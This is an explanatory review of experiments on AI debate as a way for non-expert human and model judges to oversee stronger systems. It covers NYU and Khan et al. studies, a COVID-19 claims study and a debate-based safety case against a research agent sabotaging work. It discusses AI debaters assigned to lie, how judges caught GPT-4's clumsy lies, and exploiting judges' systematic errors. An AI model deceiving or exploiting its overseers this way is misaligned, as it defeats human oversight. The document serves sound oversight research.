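The people who debated at NYU were standing in for AI systems. In July 2023, Michael and colleagues added sessions in which GPT-4 replaced the human experts while people still judged. Debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy, with judges right in 78% of 87 AI debates and 80% of 76 AI consultancies. In two later studies with newer models, judges were about ten percentage points more accurate after a debate than after a consultancy, similar to the gap with human experts.

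### GPT-4 as debater and consultant

GPT-4 received the whole story, the rules of the game and two transcripts of human sessions as examples. Its instructions were to support its claims with word-for-word quotes, never use the same quote twice and never concede its assigned answer.

GPT-4 quoted very little. Two GPT-4 debaters together gave the judge 127 characters of new quotation per round, and a GPT-4 consultant gave 169, out of 500 allowed. People quoted more than twice as much. About a third of what GPT-4 quoted in debates, and a quarter of what it quoted in consultancies, was already in the transcript, compared with 2% or 3% for people. Judges also thought the AI debaters were bad at answering each other, rating GPT-4 an average of 1.6 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 2.5 for people.

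Judges averaged −1.20 points in AI debates and −1.16 in AI consultancies. As in the human consultancies, they would have scored higher by giving each answer a 50% probability and stopping immediately.

Michael and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 wasn't yet good enough at arguing or deceiving for the format to matter. That is plausible, since an opponent helps only by bringing up passages the other side left out, and GPT-4 seldom did. But the accuracy figures don't show that the two formats were equally good, because the two-point difference has a margin of error of about 12 points.

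### A consultant that lied badly

The strangest result came from splitting the consultancies by whether the consultant defended the right answer. The human figure for honest consultants is inferred from the overall accuracy.

| Consultant | Judge accuracy when the consultant was honest | Judge accuracy when the consultant was dishonest |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 74% | 87% |
| Human | about 88% | 60% |

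Michael and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 lied so clumsily that judges could tell. A judge who caught it in a bad lie, or got it to make a good case for the other answer, could be fairly sure it was defending the wrong answer. An honest consultant never gave the judge an equally clear sign that it was honest, so the judge remained suspicious.

The judges had learned how to provoke these slips. In feedback sessions, they advised each other to ask GPT-4 for a summary of the whole story, because a consultant defending the wrong answer might reveal the right one. They also recommended asking about the other answer and looking for claims unrelated to the quotes. One suggestion was to threaten to vote against GPT-4 unless it replied only with quotes.

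Some judges seem to have been much better than others at judging with a GPT-4 consultant. The statistical model that allows for differences between judges implies that about two-thirds of them would be between 52% and 97% accurate, a far wider range than in any other condition.

Another possible explanation, besides weak debating skill, is GPT-4's training. Its developers had trained it to be helpful and honest, and Michael and colleagues acknowledge that this may have made it a poor liar. A model that summarises the story accurately when asked may understand it well. The researchers also say they may not have worked hard enough on the prompt.

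The AI sessions also came late in the study, when the judges had more practice, which may have made GPT-4's sessions look better compared with the human ones. But practice can't explain why judges did better with dishonest GPT-4 consultants than with honest ones.

Chance could explain the difference between judges' accuracy with honest and dishonest GPT-4 consultants. The percentages fit 33 correct verdicts out of 38 with dishonest consultants and 28 out of 38 with honest ones, a difference that would arise by chance about 16% of the time. Chance is a much less likely explanation for the gap between dishonest GPT-4 and dishonest people. If half of the human consultants were dishonest, a gap that large would arise by chance less than 1% of the time. So there is good evidence that GPT-4 was worse than people at lying to these judges, but only weak evidence that judges did better when it lied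 than when it was honest.

It matters whether the cause was training in honesty or a lack of skill. Michael and colleagues warn that if researchers train debaters only from models that already lean towards honesty, the best dishonest strategies may remain unknown until much more capable systems find them. Honest debaters would then have had no practice in countering them.

### Sixteen drafts of every argument

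Khan and colleagues put much more work into making the AI experts persuasive. In their main test with human judges, they had GPT-4-Turbo, a later version of GPT-4, write 16 drafts of every argument. Another copy of GPT-4-Turbo, which couldn't see the story, estimated how likely each draft was to convince a judge, and the debater used the highest-rated one. This method, called *best-of-16* sampling, needs no answer key because it selects the draft that seems most convincing, whether or not it is true.

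Every debate lasted three rounds. In each round, the two debaters wrote at the same time, using up to 150 words each, while a consultant could use up to 300. The prompts told debaters to open with their case, criticise the opponent's argument in the second round and defend their own in the third. Before each argument, the model could plan in a private scratchpad. As at NYU, the judges could see which quotations matched the story word for word.

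The researchers hired 30 people through Pareto, a data-labelling service, and kept the 21 who best combined agreement with the other judges and clear explanations of their decisions. They did not select for accuracy because that would have required knowing the right answers, which nobody would have when supervising a system on questions that people can't answer. For the same reason, they told judges whether they were right only during training, on easier questions about magazine articles.

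The main test had 953 judgments on 47 questions, divided among four formats. In an *interactive* debate or consultancy, the judge could comment after each round. In a *static* debate, the judge only read the finished transcript. In a static consultancy, GPT-4-Turbo asked the consultant questions, and a human judge then read the exchange and chose an answer.

Human judges were right 88% of the time after debates and 78% after consultancies. Debate's advantage was statistically significant in both the static formats (p = 0.001) and the interactive ones (p = 0.048). The judgments weren't independent, because each question received about 20 of them. However, the researchers had run seven smaller experiments with other questions while developing the method, and debate did better than consultancy in every one that compared them.

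The 60% accuracy of judges with no help came from a separate experiment, with 480 judgments on 24 other questions. Differences between the questions could therefore explain some of the 28-point gap between that figure and 88%, but probably not much of it, because accuracy in static debates stayed between 86% and 92% in all the batches that used versions of GPT-4.

Those batches also suggest that something other than GPT-4's basic ability lowered judges' accuracy in the 2023 NYU debates. The first batch used the same long-context version of GPT-4 as the NYU study, with only one draft of each argument, and judges were still right at least 86% of the time in static debates. The questions, judges and rules differed too, so we can't attribute the improvement to better prompts alone.

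Judges' higher accuracy with GPT-4-Turbo (88%, compared with 84% with the NYU students) also doesn't show that GPT-4-Turbo debated better. Khan and colleagues kept only questions that every reader without a time limit had called unambiguous, and they checked each pair of answers by hand. This probably removed many faulty questions of the kind that limited accuracy at NYU.

### Asking questions made no difference

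Judges were equally accurate in static and interactive debates. Khan and colleagues found this surprising, since a judge who can ask questions should be able to steer the debate towards whatever they are unsure about. But an interactive judge had only two chances to comment before the last round and couldn't ask for another round. In a survey of 16 of the judges, 44% said that more than three rounds would be useful.

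Discarding uncertain verdicts or combining several judges could improve accuracy. Keeping only static debates in which the judge was at least 75% confident would remove about a third of the verdicts, and 94% of the rest would be correct. Adding up six judges' confidence in each answer and picking the higher total raised accuracy in debates to 98%. Each judge had read a newly generated debate on the question, so this may have corrected for chance differences in the arguments as well as careless judging.

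The debaters could still improve a lot. Poor quotes from the side with the correct answer contributed to 67% of the wrong verdicts after debates. In the survey, 81% of judges said they relied mostly on quotes.

The researchers tested the value of quotes directly, but with GPT-4-Turbo rather than a human as the judge. It was most accurate when it saw only quotes, less accurate when it saw arguments with quotes, and least accurate when it saw only arguments. The arguments helped the dishonest side more than the honest side. Similarly, Parrish and colleagues found that hurried human readers did slightly worse when arguments accompanied the excerpts.

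### Persuasiveness and accuracy

Debaters should become more persuasive if training rewards them for winning. Debate works only if this helps the honest side more than the dishonest one. To test this, Khan and colleagues held a tournament among 20 AI debaters. They made the debaters by combining four language models with different ways of choosing or revising drafts. Each pair argued both sides of the same questions, so a debater couldn't do well just by being assigned the easier answers to defend.

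They ranked the debaters with *Elo ratings*, a system from chess in which the difference between two ratings predicts how often one player beats the other. A debater with rating *E*₁ should beat one with rating *E*₂ in this fraction of debates:

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400))

The GPT-4-Turbo debater in the main human test had a rating of 141. A debater based on GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, had a rating of −60, so GPT-4-Turbo should win about 76% of debates between them.

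Debaters won more often when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for debaters with higher ratings. Judges therefore became more accurate as ratings rose, even when copies of the same debater argued against each other on new questions. Choosing from more drafts helped dishonest consultants more than honest ones, and their judges became less accurate.

But all of these comparisons used language models as judges. The evidence for human judges comes from one experiment, with 519 judgments on 32 questions, that used two weaker debaters, the GPT-3.5 debater and one based on Anthropic's Claude 2.1, which was rated 79. People were less accurate in judging these debates than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 debaters, which supports the general claim.

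Differences in the debaters' ratings did not closely match differences in human judges' accuracy. Judges were about equally accurate with the two weaker debaters, whose ratings were 139 points apart. They were clearly less accurate with the Claude debater than with GPT-4-Turbo, although it was rated only 62 points lower. Khan and colleagues infer that different things persuade people and language models. If so, making a debater more persuasive to a model might help a human judge less than it helps a model judge. Even among models, the link between ratings and accuracy was weaker when one model chose the drafts and a different one judged the debate.

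The human experiment also can't separate persuasiveness from other abilities. Stronger debaters used longer quotes and more verified quotes, and GPT-4-Turbo may have been better at finding the right passage. A better test would use the same model throughout and vary only how hard it tries to persuade human judges, including when it defends the wrong answer.

Another problem is that the AI debaters sometimes admitted that their assigned answer was wrong, even when the prompt told them not to. Judges will score well when a debater admits this, but their scores don't show whether debate can expose a debater that keeps lying. Khan and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by choosing prompts that helped debaters win whichever answer they were assigned, instead of prompts that made judges more accurate. They still say it's unclear whether debate would work with deceptive models.

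### Results that stayed in the appendix

A reader on an online forum liked the experiment but thought the abstract overstated the result. It said that debate consistently helped people and models answer questions, without specifying that the questions were about hidden passages from QuALITY. The reader thought the researchers had found a task on which debate worked after it had failed on others. One of the researchers agreed that the abstract needed a qualification, and the published version names QuALITY in that sentence.

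An appendix reports experiments in which debate mostly failed to help. Before testing debate on stories the judge couldn't read, the team had GPT-4 both debate and judge questions from ten existing tests, with nothing hidden from the judge. On nine of the ten, debate was less accurate than GPT-4's best result working alone. The exception was a test about common misconceptions. In a separate trial, GPT-4 debated exam questions before a weaker model, Claude 2, which did no better than when it answered without help.

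All of these judges were models, so we can't tell from the results how people would have done. The researcher also said that the team had tried for only a few weeks and didn't consider the failures strong evidence. When GPT-4 could already answer a question correctly, the debate was mostly a distraction, and when it couldn't, the debaters also lacked the knowledge to make a good argument. Still, these tasks resemble the OpenAI physics debates more than the hidden stories do.

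The reader also asked what would happen with human debaters and GPT-4 as the judge. This might show whether debaters can exploit a judge whose weaknesses differ from their own. The team had tried something similar by giving GPT-4 the transcripts of the NYU sessions. GPT-4 judged the debates more accurately than the consultancies and agreed with the human judges much more often on the debates.

The researcher gave no figures for this test, but the agreement suggests that the NYU debates contained evidence that very different judges interpreted in the same way, while verdicts in consultancies depended more on who was judging. This agreement doesn't show that GPT-4 would be hard to fool, because the students had been writing for people. The researcher expected that debaters who knew their judge was a model would try strange tactics that might well work.

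### Judges who already have an opinion

*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* tested people who had strong views before they started, unlike readers of an obscure science-fiction story, who have no stake in the answer. The researchers recruited 68 people in the United States through Prolific, a service that finds participants for online studies. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19 and half were skeptical of them.

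The judges had to decide whether claims were true, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer aerosols than surgical masks. The 121 claims came from a dataset that experts had checked against journal articles. OpenAI's GPT-4o played the debaters and consultants, and could cite sources the researchers supplied. Each session had three rounds, and the judge could ask questions. The researchers also tested claims about climate change, but only with language models as judges.

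The study included 448 debates and 448 consultancies. Judges answered before and after each session, so the results show how much each format changed their accuracy.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream views | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Skeptical views | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |

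After the sessions, judges were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (p < 0.01). The difference was 15.2 points for judges with mainstream views and 4.7 points for skeptics. The paper's main text gives p = 0.2 for the skeptics, so their result could easily be due to chance. A chart caption gives p < 0.01 for the same difference, which is far too low for about 220 sessions in each format.

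In the table, debate improved accuracy by 7 points for both people with mainstream views and skeptics, although the abstract describes the benefit as greatest for people with mainstream views. Consultancy made people with mainstream views less accurate and skeptics more accurate. This contrast is uncertain, because a test of whether debate's advantage over consultancy depended on the judge's views wasn't significant (p = 0.13).

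The results for individual consultants help explain the pattern, because skeptics were somewhat harder to mislead in this experiment. When GPT-4o argued for the wrong answer, skeptics ended up wrong 53% of the time, compared with 71% for people with mainstream views. When it argued for the correct answer, both groups were right more than 80% of the time.

As at NYU, debate's advantage depends on the consultant being wrong about half the time. Across both groups, judges were right in 84% of sessions with a correct consultant and 37% of sessions with a wrong one. At those rates, consultancy would beat debate if the consultant were right more than about 70% of the time, compared with about 86% at NYU.

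The experiment also tests debate against prior beliefs less severely than it might seem. Before the sessions, skeptics were only 2 to 4 points less accurate than people with mainstream views, so general attitudes to COVID-19 must have had little effect on how people judged many of the claims. A harder test would use claims that skeptics confidently get wrong, and see whether debate can correct them without also misleading people who were right.

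Judges' confidence remained a weakness. The researchers measured it with the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the actual outcome, so lower is better. Judges scored 0.231 after debates and 0.335 after consultancies. Debate prevented most of the harm that misplaced confidence did in consultancies, but judges still did only slightly better than someone who always said 50%, who would score 0.25.

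### Skilled people as stand-ins

In 2023 it made sense to use student debaters as a substitute for future AI systems, because they lied much better than GPT-4 did. By 2025, however, GPT-4's clumsiness at lying was a poor guide to newer models. In the COVID-19 study, judges who started with the correct answer and then met a GPT-4o consultant defending the wrong one changed their minds about half the time. This doesn't show that GPT-4o lies better than the NYU students, because their judges were experienced debaters and could question a consultant for as long as they liked.

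Human debaters also lack some of an AI debater's advantages. A student can't write 16 versions of every argument and test each one on a simulated judge, or play thousands of practice debates. Human debates are therefore a poor test of whether a stronger dishonest tactic exists.

The experiments with AI debaters haven't settled that question either. Khan and colleagues selected persuasive drafts but did not train their main debaters to win, and the COVID-19 researchers relied on prompts. Neither group trained a debater through many attempts to deceive human judges. The finding that persuasion favours the honest side therefore comes from debaters that had little chance to learn to lie well.

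## Which design choices could explain the different results

The conflicting results all come from studies in which people did the debating, and those studies differed in almost every part of their design.

| | OpenAI physics debates, 2019–20 | NYU single-turn study, 2022 | NYU two-turn study, 2022 | NYU debates, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge lacked | Understanding of physics | Time: 90 seconds with the story | Time: five minutes with the story for each of two judgments | The story itself |
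| Who debated | Researchers and paid contractors | 14 freelance writers | New freelance writers, answering the single-turn arguments | 19 people, mostly student debaters |
| Who judged | By the end, careful people who knew little physics | 194 crowdworkers | 16 freelancers, chosen for accuracy | The same 19 people |
| Length | Several rounds, each on one disputed claim | One argument per side | One argument and one counter-argument per side | Until the judge stopped, 2.7 rounds on average |
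| Judge's questions | In some early debates | None | None | After every round |
| Verified evidence | None | Excerpts linked to the story | Excerpts linked to the story | Up to 250 characters of quotes per speech |
| Incentives | Instructions to play to win | Bonuses for persuasive writers and correct judges | The same, with judges' bonuses also depending on confidence | Leaderboards, with no effect on pay |
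| Comparison | None, only a target of 90% accuracy | The story alone, or with excerpts but no arguments | The story with excerpts but no arguments | One consultant, wrong half of the time |
| Outcome | No published accuracy; false arguments that nobody could refute | Arguments lowered accuracy by 2 to 5 points | No significant difference | 84% after debate, 74% after consultancy |

In the 2023 study, unlike the two-turn study, judges couldn't read the story, but they could ask questions and decide how many rounds a debate ran. The debaters were students instead of freelance writers, and leaderboards replaced bonuses. The 2023 study also used a stricter rule for choosing questions and compared debate with a different baseline. With this many changes and so few results, we can't attribute the different results to any one of them.

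Michael and colleagues suspect that three of the changes mattered: their debates had no fixed length, their judges could ask questions, and their judges couldn't skim the story. They say the 2022 judges had 90 seconds with the story, but that was true only in the single-turn study. The two-turn study added a round of rebuttal, which made it more like the 2023 debates, but it also gave judges much more time with the story.

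### Two different comparisons

The 2022 studies measured how much arguments help a judge who already has excerpts chosen by both sides, while the 2023 study measured how much a second expert helps a judge who would otherwise hear from only one. Both results could be true of the same debates. Suppose judges who can't see a story are right 84% of the time after a debate, 74% after a consultancy, and 84% when they see only the debaters' quotes. Debate would beat consultancy by ten percentage points even though the arguments added nothing, because the second debater would supply the quotes that a lying consultant leaves out.

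Khan and colleagues' results give this possibility some support. Their GPT-4-Turbo judge, which couldn't see the story, was more accurate with quotes alone than with quotes and arguments, as the 2022 studies would suggest. Michael and colleagues lean towards a different explanation, that a judge can trust a claim an opponent has failed to refute. If that's right, judges should do worse without the arguments.

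Nobody has published a test in which some human judges read a full debate and others read only its quotes. Running one with new judges would be fairly cheap because the 2023 transcripts are public. The test would slightly understate how useful quotes alone can be, since the debaters chose these quotes expecting to explain them.

The experiments also lack a comparison with an informed reader who has no side to defend. Michael and colleagues discuss a similar choice in law, where some countries rely on opposing advocates and others on a neutral magistrate who gathers the evidence. They point out that an AI magistrate would have to be rewarded for seeking the truth, and how to do that is the problem debate is meant to solve. In an experiment, though, a human can be the neutral reader. If that reader's excerpts helped judges as much as a debate did, then having debaters oppose each other wouldn't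 produce better evidence than an honest search. Opposition might still be useful with AI systems, because developers can't assume that the systems search honestly.

### Hiding the story

Of the three explanations that the NYU researchers offer, hiding the story from judges has the most evidence behind it. Judges who can skim the story have another source of information, and judges in the single-turn study did well above chance by skimming alone. Kenton and colleagues found that debate helped most AI judges who couldn't see a text, but did little for judges who could see everything the debaters saw. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) likewise say that debate has improved accuracy when debaters have more information than judges, but that this hasn't carried over to studies with little or no such gap.

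Parrish and colleagues came close to isolating this factor in the pilot for their two-turn study. Its 32 judges answered each question three times. For the first two answers, they read either excerpts with arguments or excerpts alone, with no time limit and no access to the passage. For the third, they could open the passage for up to five minutes. The first two answers provide almost exactly the missing comparison, but the paper reports how long judges took to give them, not how often they were right. In a survey afterwards, many judges said they had relied on the excerpts, more to rule an answer out than to choose one.

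A full experiment would give every judge the same excerpts, give only some of them a shared set of arguments, and randomly assign each judge no time, 90 seconds or five minutes with the story. If hiding the story explains the conflicting results, the arguments should help only the judges who can't see it.

### Replies and questions

In the 2022 two-turn study, writers knew that nobody would answer the last argument. In the 2023 study, the judge could always ask for another round, so a debater who lied risked exposure. Michael and colleagues think this may have led to fewer lies and more useful arguments. But writers in the two-turn study also had a reason to be careful, because their bonuses depended on the pilot's final judgments, which judges made after they had a chance to check the passage.

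Later experiments suggest that debates don't have to be open-ended. Khan and colleagues fixed theirs at three rounds, and human judges were still ten percentage points more accurate after these debates than after consultancies. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes an even simpler format. Two copies of the language model Claude 2 each wrote one argument about a QuALITY passage that the judge couldn't see, without seeing the other's argument. A judge model that read both arguments was right on 73.1% of 500 questions, compared with 67.2% for a judge that saw only the question and the answers. After the researchers trained the debaters and both judges, the figures were 77.7% and 67.0%.

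One unanswered argument per side can therefore help a judge with no other information, at least when the judge is a model. Hiding the story from the judge thus seems to matter more than letting the debaters reply. To test the effect of open-ended length, researchers could run three-round debates in which half of the debaters know that the third round is the last and the rest think there may be a fourth. If the possibility of another round discourages lying, the debaters who think there may be a fourth should make fewer false claims in the third.

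Letting judges question the debaters seems neither necessary nor sufficient for debate to work. Khan and colleagues' human judges were as accurate when they could only read a finished debate as when they could ask questions. OpenAI's early physics debates didn't work reliably even when smart judges could question the debaters. The best evidence for allowing questions is that basic misunderstandings went uncorrected in NYU's pilots without them, but the researchers published no accuracy figures for those pilots.

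Letting judges ask questions may even have narrowed the gap between debate and consultancy in 2023. Questions are probably most useful to a judge who has no opposing debater to expose a lie, and Michael and colleagues say allowing them makes consultancy a stronger baseline. An experiment could test this by letting half of the judges in each format ask questions while holding the number of rounds fixed.

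### Skilled and motivated people

The 2023 participants were mostly experienced debaters who met to discuss their mistakes. The 2022 participants were also carefully selected. Parrish and colleagues had candidates for the counter-argument job write a trial set of 15, each graded by two people, and favoured teachers, writers and lawyers as judges. Only the 2022 participants could earn more by doing well, so money doesn't explain the better result in 2023, but competition on the leaderboards might.

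Khan and colleagues found a similar advantage for debate using hired judges who got no feedback during the main experiment, so the judges don't need to be expert debaters. The skill of the people or models arguing may matter more, since debate had no advantage over consultancy when GPT-4 argued at NYU. But GPT-4 also quoted very little and had been through training meant to make it honest, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of skill. A better test would have freelance writers and student debaters argue about the same questions in front of judges from a single pool.

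Hiding the story from judges and changing the comparison could together explain the whole conflict between the 2022 and 2023 results. The other explanations may also be true, but they aren't needed to explain the results.

### Why physics is harder to settle than a story

A quotation can end a dispute about a story. When the honest debater in the debate about *The Cool War* quoted the scene with the invoice, the judge needed no special knowledge to see why it mattered. In a physics debate, the judge can't learn from a textbook definition of displacement how to apply it to an iceberg that is losing air. The judge has to follow a chain of reasoning in which every step uses unfamiliar terms in an exact sense. One bad step can make the conclusion wrong, and Barnes and Christiano found that sometimes neither debater can identify it.

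The physics debates and the 2023 debates differed in format and choice of questions as well as subject. Michael and colleagues point out that OpenAI's debates had a recursive structure and no verified evidence, and that the researchers chose tricky questions to find the limits of debate. They also say that the physics judges couldn't interact with the debaters, though some could in the early debates. To separate the effect of the subject from that of the rules, the same people would have to debate both kinds of question in the same format.

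Experiments could make some physics disputes easier to judge, because a result can settle a point much as a quote from the text can. Michael and colleagues suggest letting debaters run code in debates about a computer program, and perhaps letting them propose real experiments in debates about unsettled science. OpenAI's team, by contrast, left out the slinky question, which had clear video evidence but no good explanation. This made sense for a study of reasoning, but it excluded the kind of evidence that non-expert judges find easiest to use.

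Some questions about stories, such as those about mood, are hard to settle with quotes. Michael and colleagues have a similar worry about knowledge people gain from many examples, such as an expert's intuition or a feel for a language. People with such knowledge may not be able to point to a few passages that justify it.

### Advice for the next experiment

Judges need screening and practice. OpenAI's first online recruits judged poorly. In the single-turn study, judges' accuracy rose by about four percentage points between their first ten tasks and their last ten. The screening also has to suit the experiment. Parrish and colleagues kept the judges who did best with the passage open, who might not be the best judges of debates about a hidden passage. Michael and colleagues also recommend training judges on questions that exploit common biases, since their judges had no strong opinions about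 the stories.

Researchers should ask for probabilities, so that a judge can report that a debate didn't help. When Parrish and colleagues paid judges more for abstaining and encouraged it, judges gave fewer wrong answers, but also fewer correct ones. The plan behind the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* lets a debate end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. Letting judges express uncertainty is only useful if they recognise when they should be unsure, but the NYU judges were overconfident when they felt most certain.

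Michael and colleagues suggest requiring another round after the first and whenever the judge changes sides. In a third of the wrong verdicts in their debates, the judge had stopped at one of these points. The rule would also apply to judges who were already right, and a dishonest debater could use the extra round to win some of them over. The researchers didn't test the rule, so nobody knows how often that would happen.

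Verifying quotes is sensible, but the evidence for it is indirect because none of the human studies compared verified quotes with unverified ones. Excerpts raised accuracy in the single-turn study, and most of Khan and colleagues' judges said they relied on quotes. In Anthropic's experiments, software compared each quote with the passage and marked it as unverified if it didn't match, even when the debater had made an innocent mistake. Verification doesn't stop selective quotation, as when the *Muck Man* consultant left out seven important words.

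The questions should have settled answers. In the 2023 study, some official answers were debatable or wrong, which limited how accurate any judge could be. Outside an experiment, the best answer to a vague question may depend on why somebody asked it. Michael and colleagues suggest that debaters could find out the reason before committing to an answer, but they warn that a debater might persuade the judge to accept a harmful version of the question.

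A study should also include a single adviser, to measure what the opponent adds, and a group of judges who see only quotes, to measure what the arguments add. None of the studies with human debaters had both.

Testing these design choices would take a lot of time. The 2023 study took nearly a year from the first pilots to the final results, and each debate used about two hours of people's time. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point gap between debate and consultancy needs about 460 sessions. Finding out whether judges' questions widen that gap by another ten points would take about four times as many, or 1,840 sessions, because the researchers would be comparing two uncertain gaps. At two hours each, those sessions would take almost 3,700 hours. Showing existing transcripts to new judges takes much less time, and Michael and colleagues expect AI debaters to make it easier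 to try new rules.

### What a safety case would require of judges

A *safety case* sets out the reasons and evidence for believing that a system won't cause serious harm where people plan to use it. Buhl and colleagues, who work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, sketched one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger is that the agent might sabotage the research, for example by producing false results. The company trains it through debate and has to defend four claims:

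- Training has found strategies that neither debater can improve on by much.
- Debaters using those strategies give wrong answers in at most a small fraction of cases.
- Continued training keeps that fraction small while the agent is working.
- The agent can't cause unacceptable harm with so few errors.

The claim about wrong answers depends on human judgment. In the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, each debate follows one branch of the tree of possible arguments, and a model that imitates human judges decides the result. The company would have to show that people's systematic error is small and that the model imitates them closely enough. Random mistakes should average out over training, but training can reward the agent for exploiting mistakes that people make consistently.

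A judge accuracy of 84% doesn't show how much of the error is systematic. If the error were systematic, different judges would tend to get the same questions wrong. In the 2023 debates, outcomes varied about as much within a question as they did overall, but this is only weak evidence against systematic error because the study had about 1.5 debates per question. Khan and colleagues reached 98% accuracy by combining six judges' confidence, which also suggests that many of the mistakes in their debates were random.

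Buhl and colleagues propose using trial debates to assess judges. In mathematics, researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers, but people who judge well there may not judge well elsewhere. In fields without known answers, researchers can only check that verdicts look reasonable and don't show familiar biases. It's also unclear how small the judges' systematic error would have to be. Experiments that use questions with settled answers are easier to interpret, but they can't show how people judge when nobody knows the answer.

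The NYU judges considered a whole transcript, but the judges in the sketch would rule only on the small claim at the end of a branch, as in OpenAI's recursive physics debates. OpenAI has not published accuracy figures for those debates. A QuALITY story takes half an hour to read, while the agent's research tasks would take a person 5 to 15 days, and some of their answers may depend on research experience that is hard to put into a step-by-step argument.

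The iceberg problem could also return, because Buhl and colleagues had prover-estimator debate in mind, which doesn't include cross-examination. A debater could give a term different meanings in two branches, and no judge would see both. They hope a later protocol can combine prover-estimator debate with cross-examination.

They share some of the NYU team's practical concerns. They suggest giving judges better tools, finding the right number and type of judges, and letting debaters block claims that people are likely to get systematically wrong. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish, and say the overall argument isn't strong with current techniques.

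*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises work on alignment safety cases in general for departing from practice in older safety-critical industries. Engineers in those industries use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, while AI researchers have mostly presented it as a justification for deploying a finished system. Following the older practice in debate would mean retesting the judges as the debaters change. Michael and colleagues similarly recommend that people keep checking AI judges as debaters improve and move on to new subjects.
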